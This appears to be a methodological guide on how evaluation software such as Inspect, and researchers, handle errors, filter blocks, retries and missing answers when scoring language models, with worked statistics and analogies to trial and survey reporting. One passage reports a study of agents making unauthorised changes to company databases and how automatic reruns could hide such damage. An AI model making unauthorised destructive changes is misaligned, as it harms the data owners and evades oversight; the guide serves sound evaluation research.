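Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 70% of the 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set. That range is wide enough to affect a comparison with a rival that attempted all 500 and scored within a point or two. If both companies published results for each problem, readers could compare the models on the 477 they share.

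## Inspect: how an evaluation framework's settings decide what is counted

Many researchers never write their own rules for failed runs, because the software that sends their prompts and collects the answers already has some. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released one widely used program, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. According to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, Inspect's companion library has more than 200 ready-made tests, and the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR build their own tests on Inspect. Inspect's default settings can therefore affect rates in many studies.

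### Verdicts, errors and unscored answers

Inspect calls each test item a sample and the code that grades it a scorer. A scorer can return a verdict, such as correct or incorrect, which counts towards the rate. If the scorer stops with an error, for instance because a grader model's API is down, the sample gets no score. A scorer can also finish without a verdict and mark the sample as unscored, which keeps it out of the rate.

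The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four samples. The model answers one correctly and one incorrectly, the scorer crashes on the third, and the grader model returns an unreadable grade for the fourth. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. With two of the four verdicts missing, the worst-case bounds on accuracy are 1/4 and 3/4.

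Now suppose the error on the third sample came earlier, while the model was still solving the problem. With the "score_on_error" option, Inspect grades whatever the model had produced by then. If that partial work is wrong, the reported accuracy falls to 1/3.

In the first case, Inspect reports two scored samples and one unscored, which accounts for only three of the four. The fourth had an error, which Inspect stores with the sample, and it is in neither count. A scorer can also return nothing, which is meant for questions outside its scope, such as an essay in a set of coding tasks. Those samples are not added to the unscored count either. To count every missing sample, a researcher has to compare the number scored with the size of the test set.

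Inspect converts verdicts to numbers, with 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct and 0 for incorrect or no answer. By default, it also converts unrecognised text to 0. The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Scorers* gives the example of a scorer that returns the word "pass". Unless the researcher supplies a conversion rule, a model that passed every sample would have an accuracy of 0%.

| What happened | Inspect's default | Settings that change it |
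|---|---|---|
| Error while the model is working | Stops the whole run | "fail_on_error" can leave the sample out, "retry_on_error" runs it again, "score_on_error" grades the partial work |
| Error while grading | Stops the whole run | "fail_on_error" can leave the sample out, "retry_on_error" runs it again |
| Filter block | Grades whatever exists, usually as 0 | "fail_on_refusal" turns the block into an error, "fallback_models" sends the request to another model |
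| Answer not in the requested format | Incorrect | A scorer with different rules |
| Unreadable grade | Unscored and left out | A scorer with different rules |

### Tolerating errors

By default, Inspect stops a run at the first error. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, the guide for the companion library Inspect Evals, argues that failing fast is better than silently running broken code. But a long run on an unreliable API would rarely finish under this rule, so researchers can relax it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* explains that setting "fail_on_error" to 0.1 lets a run finish with errors in up to 10% of its samples. Inspect leaves the failed samples out of the reported rate and displays a warning. If 100 of 1,000 samples fail and the model gets 540 of the other 900 right, the reported accuracy is 60%, and the worst-case bounds are 54% and 64%.

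Failures can still affect the results under the strict default, because researchers usually resume a stopped run. Inspect's "eval-retry" command keeps the completed samples and reruns only the failed ones.

The option "score_on_error" suits tests in which an agent's crash counts as a result. It resembles the Terminal-Bench rule of grading whatever an agent had left in the sandbox when time ran out. Inspect keeps both the error and the score in the log. If the scorer can't handle partial work, however, the sample gets no score and is left out of the rate. A crashed sample's zero can also be replaced when researchers run a group of tests with the "eval_set" function, because if that function retries a test, it reruns the samples that had errors, even those that already have a score.

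*SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether written instructions help agents, always counts runs without a scored result as zero. It reports 78 such runs out of 9,396; in 72 of them, a command exceeded its time limit. Agents fully solved 31.3% of tasks without the instructions and 47.7% with them, a gain of 16.4 points. Excluding the unscored runs, as Inspect would if set to tolerate errors, raises the gain only to about 16.7 points, because under 1% of runs are missing a score.

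If the whole program crashes, for example because the computer runs out of memory, Inspect can recover the finished samples, and by default a later retry reruns those that were still in progress. These tend to be the slow ones, since a sample that takes an hour is more likely to be running when the crash happens than one that takes a minute. If the same samples hang every time, the researcher can have Inspect record them as errors and close the run. This leaves slow samples out of the score, which raises it if slow samples fail more often.

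### Filter blocks

When a content filter blocks a response, Inspect calls it a refusal and records the stop reason "content_filter". By default Inspect does not treat the block as an error, so the scorer grades whatever the model had produced. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* warns that the score is typically zero and looks the same as a real failure at the task.

With "fail_on_refusal" turned on, Inspect treats a block as an error. The first block would then stop the whole run unless the researcher also sets Inspect to tolerate errors, in which case the blocked samples are excluded from the denominator. Changing these settings alone would raise Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond from about 56% to about 94%.

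Turning on both "fail_on_refusal" and "score_on_error" is probably the most informative choice for a tester who does not use a fallback. The blocked samples stay in the denominator, usually as zeros, and the log marks each one as an error, so a reader can count the blocks and calculate the rate without them. The error message also includes the policy area that triggered the filter, if the provider named one.

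Inspect's built-in "react" agent does not retry a blocked step by default, while its built-in "deepagent" retries it up to three times. Suppose a filter blocks a certain step 30% of the time, independently on each attempt. The filter would stop "react" in 30% of runs but "deepagent" in only 0.8% (0.3^4), and a tester could mistake this for a difference in skill. If the filter always made the same decision about the same request, retries would not help and the two agents would do equally well.

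### Unreadable answers and unreadable grades

Suppose a prompt tells the model to end with "ANSWER:" and a letter, and the model leaves this line out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* explains that Inspect's built-in scorer for this format marks the sample as incorrect and records the reason as "invalid_response_format". But if a grader model's reply contains no readable grade, Inspect leaves the sample unscored and records "grader_failed". The institute reasons that following the format is part of the model's task, while the grader is part of the measuring instrument, so a grader failure is not evidence about whether the model's answer was right.

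This distinction works well when a model finishes its answer but ignores the format. It works less well for truncated responses, which often lose their last line, because Inspect then records a format violation even though the model might have followed the instructions. Inspect gives the reason "no_response" when a reasoning model uses all its tokens before writing any visible text, and it may give the same reason when a filter block leaves the answer empty. Researchers also need the stop reason to separate these cases.

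*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models know the foundations of early reading, drops unreadable answers from the denominator, whereas Inspect counts them as wrong. If the benchmark's software can't find the chosen letter in a multiple-choice answer, it uses a language model to read the answer, and drops the answer only if that fails too. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them readably, and gets 60 of those right. Its accuracy would be 60% under Inspect's rule and 75% if all 20 unreadable answers were dropped.

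The higher figure overstates the accuracy of a model that rambles when it can't answer, while the lower one counts "the second option" as wrong because the software accepts only "B". Using a second reader first is a good compromise because it leaves fewer answers in dispute. The benchmark also records how it obtained each verdict, so people reading the results can separate answers in the strict format from those that only the second reader could interpret.

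### How often graders fail

How often graders fail depends mostly on the grader and the output format. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models. Overall, 5.8% were unreadable, but for the smallest model the share was 23%. The researchers calculated each grader's error rate in three ways, by counting unreadable judgments as positive, counting them as negative, or dropping them. The choice changed the rate by up to 6.1 percentage points, but by less than two points for five of the seven models.

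A fixed output format can prevent most of these failures. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how consistent graders are, about 24% of one grader's verdicts were unreadable, while another grader had almost no unreadable verdicts. The researchers then forced the graders to put the verdict in a separate field after the explanation, and at least 99.8% of verdicts were readable for every grader and benchmark.

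A low failure rate is better evidence that excluding failures has not biased a comparison than a similar failure rate in both conditions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) excluded unreadable scores from its comparisons because they made up less than 3% of each grader's output and had similar causes whether or not the researchers had altered the input. Only the low percentage limits how far the missing scores could have shifted a rate.

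Format rules do not help if a filter blocks the grader. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to grade Portuguese-language models on a set of questions that included six about safety. Claude's filter blocked the grading of two of the six, whatever the tested model had answered. The safety average therefore covered only four questions, without any note of this in the reports. Menezes and colleagues searched their earlier results and found the same gap in all eight files from this test.

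Menezes and colleagues' own model averaged 9.00 out of 10 on the four graded questions. With the two lost scores included, its average could have been anywhere from 6.3, if both were 1 (the lowest score), to 9.3, if both were 10. All the models were still compared on the same four questions, because the filter blocked the same two for each. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of graded answers beside each average.

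Counting a grader's refusal as another verdict can also mislead. *JudgeSense* (2026) measures whether a grader changes its verdict when the grading prompt is reworded. If refusals counted as a third verdict, a grader that refused everything would appear perfectly consistent. *JudgeSense* therefore excludes refusals from its main score and compares graders on the items that all of them judged. It also reports a worst-case score that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

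The tested model's answer still exists after a grader fails, so the simplest repair is to grade it again with Inspect's "inspect score" command. Inspect's built-in graders do not retry automatically when a grade is unreadable. If the grader's API fails and "retry_on_error" is on, Inspect may rerun the whole sample, which gives the tested model a second attempt because of a fault in the grader.

### Unscored answers hidden by averaging

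Researchers often run each sample several times to reduce chance variation. An epoch in Inspect is one pass through the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* explains that Inspect averages a sample's scores across epochs before it calculates the overall rate. Inspect leaves unscored epochs out of the average, so a sample with one correct and one unscored epoch averages 1.0. It counts as one scored sample and no unscored ones.

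The unscored count can therefore be zero even though many grades are missing. Suppose a test runs each of 100 questions five times and loses 20% of the grades at random. About 100 of the 500 grades are missing, but a question counts as unscored only if all five of its grades are missing, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. Inspect would most likely report 100 scored samples and no unscored ones.

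Averaging within each question first can correct for losing more grades on some questions than on others. Suppose a model always gets one question right and always gets another wrong, and the researcher runs each ten times. The grader fails on five runs of the second question. Pooling the 15 remaining grades gives an accuracy of 67%, while averaging within each question first gives the correct 50%. This is the same correction as weighting by topic in Example B, and it works as long as every question has at least one grade left and the chance of losing a grade depends only on the question.

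Inspect keeps unscored results in the individual epoch scores, so researchers can count them there. The averaged results may also lack the reasons for the failures, because Inspect can discard a sample's reasons if they differ between epochs. If researchers turn averaging off, the standard metrics use every scored run separately.

### What a new attempt can restore

AISI warns in its guide to errors that retries can shift the distribution of results. If only certain inputs trigger a bug in an agent, those inputs get more attempts and may be more likely to succeed. Inspect therefore leaves "retry_on_error" off by default. When a researcher turns it on, the log keeps the errors that led to each retry, but Inspect scores only the final attempt.

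Whether a retry corrects a rate depends on what caused the loss. In Example A, a filter blocks 30% of hazardous answers and 5% of the others. Suppose every prompt has a 20% chance of a hazardous answer on each attempt, and the researcher resends each blocked prompt until an answer arrives. Each attempt has a 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 probability of producing a hazardous answer that gets through, and a 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 probability of producing a harmless one that does. The answer that finally arrives is therefore hazardous with probability 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%. Dropping the blocked calls would have given the same rate, because the filter blocks the same proportions of new answers as of old ones.

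The retries also make the bias harder to notice, because the researcher has 1,000 answers to 1,000 prompts and nothing appears to be missing. A log of every attempt would include about 1,111 calls, 111 of them blocked. The worst-case bounds over all the calls are 14% and 24%, the same as without retries.

The result would be more accurate if the prompts differed in risk. Suppose 200 prompts always drew hazardous answers and the other 800 never did. As long as the filter sometimes let a hazardous answer through, each prompt would eventually get its usual answer, and the rate would be 20%. If the prompts varied less sharply but had the same average risk, the rate would be between 15.6% and 20%.

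In Example B the filter reads only the prompt and blocks 40% of the questions about toxic compounds. If its decision varies between attempts, resending eventually brings in all 500 answers about toxic compounds, 150 of them hazardous. Adding the 50 hazardous answers about household chemistry gives 200/1,000, the correct rate of 20%. Retries work here because, for any given prompt, the chance of a block doesn't depend on the answer. If the filter always blocks the same prompts, however, the rate stays at 17.5% no matter how often they are resent. Rewording a blocked prompt until it passes would produce an answer to a different question.

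Random server errors are like Example B. Timeouts, like truncation, can resemble Example A, because they favour short answers on every attempt.

### Retrying an agent's own crashes

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time, gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, and crashes through its own fault the other 30%. If crashes count as failures, its success rate is 40%. If the tester retries each crash once, the 30% of runs that crashed get another 40% chance, so the rate rises to 40% + 0.3 × 40%, or 52%. With unlimited retries, it rises to 40/70, or 57.1%, the same as if the tester had dropped the crashes. In general, if s is the chance of success, c the chance of a crash, and k the number of retries allowed, then

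success rate = s(1 − c^(k+1)) / (1 − c)

A second agent that never crashes and solves 45% of tasks gains nothing from this rule, so one retry is enough to reverse the ranking.

| Treatment of crashes | Agent that crashes | Agent that never crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| One retry | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Two retries | 55.6% | 45.0% |
| Unlimited retries | 57.1% | 45.0% |

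Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, found a rule of this kind in software he was using to measure how often agents make unauthorised changes to company databases. After any error, the software reran the whole sample up to five times with a new random seed and kept only the last attempt. Khurdi calls this "hidden resampling". It could have hidden the behaviour he wanted to measure, because an agent might damage a database and then crash, and the rerun would start with an undamaged copy.

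Khurdi limited the software to one attempt and counted a run as damaging if it did damage before crashing. He also reports an upper bound that counts crashes without damage as damaging. On a task about reassigning customer cases, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused no damage in 16 runs, but six of them crashed, so the upper bound is 37.5%. He also checked 76 places in the code that handle errors, in case other faults of the same kind had gone unnoticed.

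Khurdi kept one other retry, which repeats a failed call to the model up to three times within a run. He argues that this does not distort his results, because the retry is part of the system he is testing and a run still counts as one run. This is right for measuring how the complete system behaves, but less safe for measuring the model alone, since a call can fail because of what the model was writing. He acknowledges that a repeated call draws a new sample from the model and that the log does not record these retries.

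Continuing an interrupted run avoids some of this bias, because the agent keeps its earlier progress and mistakes. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog*, Inspect's retries resume from the latest saved checkpoint as of version 0.3.287, released on 31 October 2026. If a test saves checkpoints, the same setting may therefore give different results in different versions.

### Rules for retrying

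A tester should decide which failures to retry before the run and without looking at the scores. A rule that retries only failed runs can never lower a success rate. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) faced a similar risk because it could exclude a run only if a simulated user's wrong answer might have changed a criterion that the run had failed. This rule could remove failed runs but not successful ones. When the researchers removed these exclusions altogether, no agent's rate changed by more than 0.8 percentage points.

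The decision to retry must ignore the score, and the failure must also have a cause outside the agent, because a crash can be a failure at the task, as the crashing agent shows. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with the files on a personal computer, retries malformed outputs, empty answers, some tool failures and timeouts, but keeps wrong answers as failures. An agent that produces nothing when it is stuck therefore gets another chance, while one that guesses wrongly does not. *ThunderSync* (2026), a study of faster training for agents, has a safer rule. It retries only after an infrastructure fault, using the same task, model checkpoint and random seed, and counts mistakes, refusals and exhausted budgets as failures.

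Every model or prompt in a comparison should have the same retry rule and the same retry limit. The rule should also cover reruns that a researcher starts by hand, since people are more likely to investigate a surprisingly low score than a surprisingly high one. If a fault affected a whole batch, the tester should rerun all of it, including samples that seemed to finish normally. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI testing bodies, tells evaluators to document each fault and consider whether to rerun the affected part.

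Testers should also keep every attempt, not just the one they score, so that readers can calculate the score under any of the rules in the table. Readers couldn't tell from the final attempts alone whether the 57.1% came from a reliable agent or from one that crashed in 30% of its runs.

Finally, testers should compare the results of retried samples with those of samples that finished the first time, as AISI recommends. A difference is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove bias, and its absence doesn't rule bias out. With unlimited retries, the crashing agent succeeds on 57.1% of both groups, even though the retries raised its score by 17 points. In Example B, 17.5% of the first-time answers are hazardous, compared with 30% of the retried ones, even though the retries corrected the rate. Comparing samples within the same topic would remove that false alarm. To detect the agent's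 inflated score, the tester would have to look at what caused the crashes and recalculate the rate, counting the crashes as failures.

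## Recording outcomes and reporting missing data

The repairs described so far relied on details that researchers kept, such as the length of each answer or the topic of each blocked prompt. To make such repairs possible, researchers have to save every attempt, sort the attempts by a fixed rule, and publish the count in each category alongside the rate. Medical researchers and pollsters have had standard methods for this since the 1990s, and most of them also suit experiments on language models.

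### One row per attempt

A log should have one row for every attempt, including attempts that a retry later replaced. The code should create the row before it sends the request, and add the raw response before extracting an answer or assigning a score. If the program crashes while waiting for a response, the unfinished row shows that a call was under way. If researchers later find a fault in the parser, like the search that missed curved apostrophes, they can fix it and run it again on the saved responses.

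Without such a log, researchers have to reconstruct their attempts from the output. Vogelsmeier and colleagues should have had 220,000 rows, one for each rating by an imaginary student, but they had 263,050. Some rows had no ID or question number, and some had repeated names. They separated the duplicates by name, ID and demographic details or, where these were also identical, by the order of the questions. This left between 606 and 984 of the 1,000 students requested from each model. An attempt number on each row would have shown whether the extra rows came from repeated requests.

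| Field | What researchers can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Prompt ID, exact text, topic and condition | Compare the same prompt in two conditions, or weight by topic |
| Attempt number and reason for any retry | Count the failures that a later success replaced |
| Model requested and model that answered | Separate the model's work from a fallback model's |
| Settings, including token limit, time limit, fallback and software version | Find out whether a limit or a default caused the loss |
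| Raw response or error | Correct a faulty parser or reclassify the attempt |
| Stop reason and any details | Distinguish a block or a truncation from a blank or finished answer |
| Token counts, with reasoning counted separately | Calculate the score at lower limits, or find models that ran out of tokens before writing any text |
| Start and finish times | Match losses to an outage or a change in a filter |
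| Grader's input, instructions and raw reply | Grade the answer again, or find out why it has no verdict |
| Outcome category and the rule that assigned it | Check or change the classification |

Each agent run should have its own row, linked to a row for each model call. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the agent software and the model provider, which makes it hard to work out later exactly what the agent saw. They also want the log to include the grader's input, scoring instructions and decision, because the grader can cause a misleading score.

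Evaluation software may not save all of this unless researchers configure it to. According to UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry*, Inspect always logs the raw request and response when a call returns an error, but has a separate option, "log-model-api", to log them for every call. Researchers studying filter blocks should turn this on, because Anthropic returns a block as a normal response rather than an error. By default, Inspect also retries failed model calls without limit and sets no timeout, so an outage may show up only as a group of slow samples.

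Official guidance covers most of these fields. NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs for both the tested model and the grader, and to record the provider, the model version, the exact version of the code and whether safeguards were on. It also tells them to categorise failures systematically, but leaves the choice of categories to them and treats the interpretation of results as out of scope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology released draft guidance in January 2026, which its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as preliminary. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Evaluators who followed all this advice would still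 have to choose a rule for calculating each rate, but they could recalculate it under any other rule.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by staff from the UK and US government institutes and several research groups, leaves open whether to exclude affected logs, fill in the missing values or proceed with incomplete data, because the choice depends on the goal of the analysis.

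### Assigning each attempt to one category

Many attempts fit more than one category. For example, a reply can begin with a refusal and also reach the token limit. Researchers can assign each attempt to exactly one category by applying a series of tests in a fixed order and stopping at the first one it meets.

1. If the stop reason, error code or block reason shows that a safety filter intervened, the attempt is a filter block, even if some text arrived first.
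2. If a time limit ended the attempt, it timed out.
3. If the stop reason shows that the output reached a token limit, the attempt is truncated, even if it has no visible text.
4. If there was any other error, the connection dropped or the reply is empty, the attempt is a failed call.
5. If the model finished its reply but declined or avoided the task, the attempt is a written refusal.
6. If the grader gave no valid verdict, the attempt is unscored.
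7. Any other attempt is answered.

The program should test for filter blocks first, because a block can look like an error, an empty reply or a partial answer. It should test for truncation before it tests for empty replies, because a truncated reply can be empty. Providers add new codes, so the program should flag unrecognised stop reasons and errors for a person to check.

The category records only how the attempt ended, so the score needs a field of its own.

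| Attempt | Category | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| No text, and the output reached the token limit | Truncated | Number of reasoning tokens |
| No text, and a natural stop | Failed call | Whether it followed a tool call |
| A filter stops the answer after 300 words | Filter block | The partial text, left ungraded |
| A fallback model answers a blocked request | Filter block, plus a second row for the fallback's answer | Which model wrote each part |
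| The right answer appears, but the explanation runs out of tokens | Truncated | The score |
| An agent finishes the task but runs out of time while checking it | Timed out | The score for the work it left |
| The model objects, then does the task | Answered | A flag for partial refusal |
| The model asks for more information | Written refusal | A flag for clarification |
| A filter blocks the grader | Unscored | The grader's stop reason |

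Readers may disagree about requests for more information, and the flag lets them move those attempts to another category.

Ready-made categories need checking against these cases. NVIDIA's *Scoring* describes evaluation software that sorts failures into seven types, including refusals, timeouts, rate limits, empty replies and format errors. It usefully separates an agent that runs out of time from a model call that times out. But it has no type for filter blocks or truncation, so a truncated answer would probably count as empty or as a format error. The software detects refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry", so an apology with no answer fits both the refusal test and the format test. Its label depends on which test runs first. The software detects rate limits by looking for "429" or "rate" in the error message. If this is a simple text search, "failed to generate" would also match, because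 "generate" contains "rate".

Refusals by agents are especially hard to find with keywords. When Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly low scores on a set of cybersecurity challenges, they searched the agents' messages for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few refusals, but reading the transcripts turned up others that contained none of these words. They then had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four groups. Two of these groups count as written refusals in the order above: "critical" refusals, where the agent never attempts the task, and "indirect" refusals, where it avoids the task without saying so. "Partial" refusals, where the agent objects but makes real progress, count as answered if they have a score.

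### Participant flow and response rates

Researchers who run randomised medical trials report their losses under a guideline called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials). The *CONSORT 2025 statement* contains a 30-item checklist and a flow diagram. The diagram begins with everyone assessed for the trial and then divides into a branch for each treatment. Each branch gives the number of people assigned to the treatment, the number who received it, the number lost before the main measurement and the number analysed, with reasons for the losses (CONSORT, 2025). The diagram is partly meant to expose bias. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that participants excluded after allocation are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the study.

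A diagram for a model study would begin with the prompts in the test set and the reasons for removing any before the run. Each model or condition would then have a branch showing the attempts sent, the losses in each outcome category and the answers analysed. Accelerate Bench already reports much of this information in a table of its runs.

Even careful researchers can leave gaps that such a diagram would reveal. Before their study of refusals, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that every combination of model and evaluation had the same number of samples. Yet the resulting database has 1,247 transcripts from four models. That number is not divisible by four, so at least one model must have contributed fewer transcripts than another. A count for each model would show which.

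Trials with adequate flow diagrams tend to explain their exclusions. *Adherence to participant flow diagrams in trials on postoperative pain management* reviewed 570 trials of pain treatment after hip and knee replacements. All 240 trials with an adequate diagram either gave reasons for excluding patients or reported no exclusions, while 45% of the other 330 did not mention reasons. But 86% of the trials with an adequate diagram didn't mention how they had handled missing outcomes, compared with 94% of the others. Researchers therefore need to report how they scored missing outcomes as well as how many there were. The review can't show that the diagrams caused the better reporting, because careful researchers may be more likely to include one.

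Pollsters use a set of codes from *Standard Definitions* (2023), published by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). The University of Michigan's *DMSS LL Disposition Codes and Outcome Rates* (2025) tells survey staff to place every sampled case in one of four groups: interviews, eligible people who gave no interview, cases whose eligibility is unknown, and ineligible cases. AAPOR urges all practitioners to use the codes in every report so that readers can compare surveys.

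*AAPOR Survey Outcome Rates* defines response rates using the codes. Response Rate 1 divides complete interviews by all cases that are or might be eligible. Response Rate 2 adds partial interviews to the numerator. Response Rate 3 counts only complete interviews, but its denominator includes only the share of cases of unknown eligibility, e, that the pollster estimates to be eligible. Suppose a survey has 600 complete interviews, 200 eligible people who did not complete one and 200 unknown cases. Response Rate 1 is 600/1,000, or 60%. If e is one half, Response Rate 3 is 600/900, or 67%.

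Researchers who test models usually know that every prompt was eligible, so a simple answer rate is enough. An exception is a study in which the second question depends on the first answer, because if the first answer is lost, the researcher doesn't know whether the model should have received the second question. Refusals also need different treatment than in polling, where a refused interview gives the pollster no data. A model that refuses to give hazardous instructions has shown the behaviour that the study measures.

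### Choosing what the rate should mean

Researchers have to decide what they are trying to measure before they can decide whether a blocked answer is missing. In its 2019 addendum E9(R1), the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets standards for drug trials, asks researchers to define their estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate.

The addendum separates intercurrent events from missing data. An intercurrent event happens after treatment begins and changes what the outcome means or whether it exists, as when a patient switches drugs. Missing data are outcomes that would have been meaningful but that nobody collected. A dropped connection in a model study is almost always missing data. A filter block could be either. The table shows how to treat it under four of the ICH's strategies for intercurrent events, using Example A, in which a filter stops 100 of 1,000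 answers, 60 of them hazardous.

| ICH strategy | Equivalent in a model study | Hazardous rate in Example A |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | The block is part of the outcome and counts as "not hazardous" | 14% |
| Treatment policy | Score whatever the service delivers, including answers from a fallback model | 14% with no fallback; 14.5% if a fallback model gives hazardous instructions on 5 of the blocked calls |
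| Hypothetical | What the model would have answered if there had been no filter | 20%, which the log can't reveal |
| Principal stratum | Only prompts that would get an answer in every condition | Depends on the other conditions |

The ICH's fifth strategy, "while on treatment", uses only what happened before the event. Terminal-Bench's rule for grading timeouts works in a similar way.

Principal strata are easier to study in models than in people. A patient usually receives only one of the treatments, so doctors can't observe who would have stayed in the trial under both. A researcher can send a model the same prompt in every condition and keep the prompts that get an answer each time, as in the comparison of four models on the GPQA questions they had all finished. But a prompt that gets an answer once may be blocked on the next attempt. Sending each prompt several times would show which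 ones almost always get an answer. The comparison would still apply only to those prompts, which may be the harmless or easy ones.

In a sensitivity analysis under E9(R1), researchers vary their assumptions but keep the estimand the same. Claude Fable 5's two scores on GPQA Diamond, one with a fallback and one counting blocks as failures, have different estimands, so the gap between them doesn't measure how uncertain either score is.

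### Correcting for recorded causes

If a study aims at the hypothetical estimand, researchers can sometimes correct for the lost answers. The simplest method, inverse-probability weighting, gives each observed answer a weight of one divided by its probability of being observed. In Example B, the filter lets through every question about household chemistry and 60% of those about toxic compounds. The 50 hazardous answers about household chemistry therefore keep a weight of 1, while the 90 about toxic compounds each get a weight of 1/0.6 and together count as 150. The weighted total is 200 hazardous answers out of 1,000, which gives the correct rate of 20%.

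This correction makes the estimate less precise. The standard error rises from about 1.3 percentage points to 1.5, because a smaller group of answers now represents all 500 questions about toxic compounds. If only 7% of the answers on a topic remained, each would count about 14 times, and one unusual answer could noticeably change the result.

Weighting can't correct the estimate in Example A, because nothing in the log predicts which answers the filter stops. Every answer that passes the filter gets the same weight, 1/0.9, so the hazardous rate stays at 15.6%. A correction would need evidence from outside the log. If the provider disclosed that the filter stops 30% of hazardous answers and 5% of the rest, the researcher could calculate that there were 140/0.7 = 200 hazardous answers and 760/0.95 = 800 others before filtering.

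Researchers seldom know the survival probabilities exactly and have to estimate them. A doubly robust method protects against some mistakes in these estimates by combining them with a second set of predictions, about the behaviour itself. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study this method for human ratings of model answers. As before, X is what the study has recorded about a call, Y is its score, and R is 1 if the score arrived and 0 if not. The predicted score is m(X), and the estimated chance that a score arrives is π(X). The estimate is the average over all calls, including the lost ones, of

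m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / π(X)

The first part is a prediction for every call. The second part corrects that prediction using the errors on the calls that arrived, weighted as above. The method gives the right answer in large samples if either m or π is correct, and Example B shows how.

| Predicted hazardous rate m (household, toxic) | Estimated chance of an answer π (household, toxic) | Result |
|---|---|---|
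| Right: 10%, 30% | Right: 100%, 60% | 20% |
| Wrong: 17.5%, 17.5% | Right: 100%, 60% | 20% |
| Right: 10%, 30% | Wrong: 80%, 80% | 20% |
| Wrong: 17.5%, 17.5% | Wrong: 80%, 80% | 17.5% |

If m and π are both slightly wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so it is usually small. But both use only what the study recorded, so the method can't fix Example A either. It also requires some non-missing answers for every kind of prompt.

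Zeng and colleagues tested the method on human ratings of the quality, creativity, humour and toxicity of 81,937 messages from 9,808 branching conversations. They hid some of the ratings and tried to recover the true averages. When they ignored the hidden ratings, their confidence intervals missed the true averages. The doubly robust estimates came closer, but the interval for humour included the true average only after they allowed for similarities between messages in the same conversation. Researchers who send each prompt many times should make the same allowance, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

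In this test, which ratings were hidden depended only on features the method could use, so the method's main assumption was true by design. The result supports the formula, but it can't show that real ratings go missing in that way. For real data, Zeng and colleagues suggest calculating how strongly an unrecorded cause would have to be related to both the data loss and the scores to overturn a finding. Researchers can then compare that strength with that of the causes they have recorded.

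### A report for two conditions

Suppose a team tests whether telling a model to reason in a scratchpad makes it more likely to give hazardous chemistry instructions. The team sends the same 1,000 prompts with and without that instruction and retries each failed call up to twice. A complete report could look like this.

| | Plain prompt | Scratchpad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
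| Attempts | 1,034 | 1,031 |
| Failed calls replaced by a retry | 34 | 31 |
| Final outcome: answered | 800 | 690 |
| Answered with hazardous instructions | 160 | 187 |
| Final outcome: written refusal | 100 | 90 |
| Final outcome: filter block | 60 | 150 |
| Final outcome: truncated | 15 | 50 |
| Final outcome: timed out | 5 | 5 |
| Final outcome: failed call | 10 | 10 |
| Final outcome: unscored | 10 | 5 |
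| Hazardous rate when the model doesn't refuse | 160/800 = 20.0% | 187/690 = 27.1% |
| Hazardous rate with lost answers dropped | 160/900 = 17.8% | 187/780 = 24.0% |
| Hazardous rate with lost answers as harmless | 160/1,000 = 16.0% | 187/1,000 = 18.7% |
| Worst-case bounds for the model | 16.0% to 26.0% | 18.7% to 40.7% |
| Worst-case bounds for the service | 16.0% to 20.0% | 18.7% to 25.7% |

The bounds for the service are narrower because a filter block there is a known "no", which leaves only the other four kinds of loss uncertain. If the study compared groups of people mentioned in the prompts, the table would also need a refusal rate for each group.

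If the team dropped the lost answers, it would report a rise of 6.2 points with a p-value of about 0.002. If it counted them as harmless, it would report a rise of 2.7 points that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). In the worst case, the change in the model's rate could be anything from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 24.7, so even the direction is uncertain.

That range includes some unlikely combinations. In a tipping-point analysis, researchers vary their assumption about the missing answers until the conclusion changes, then judge whether the assumption that changed it is believable. Here the team is missing 100 answers to plain prompts and 220 to scratchpad prompts. The table shows the change in the hazardous rate, in percentage points, for different assumptions about the two groups.

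| Hazardous share of lost plain answers | 0% of lost scratchpad answers hazardous | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2.7 | +7.1 | +13.7 | +24.7 |
| 20% | +0.7 | +5.1 | +11.7 | +22.7 |
| 50% | −2.3 | +2.1 | +8.7 | +19.7 |
| 100% | −7.3 | −2.9 | +3.7 | +14.7 |

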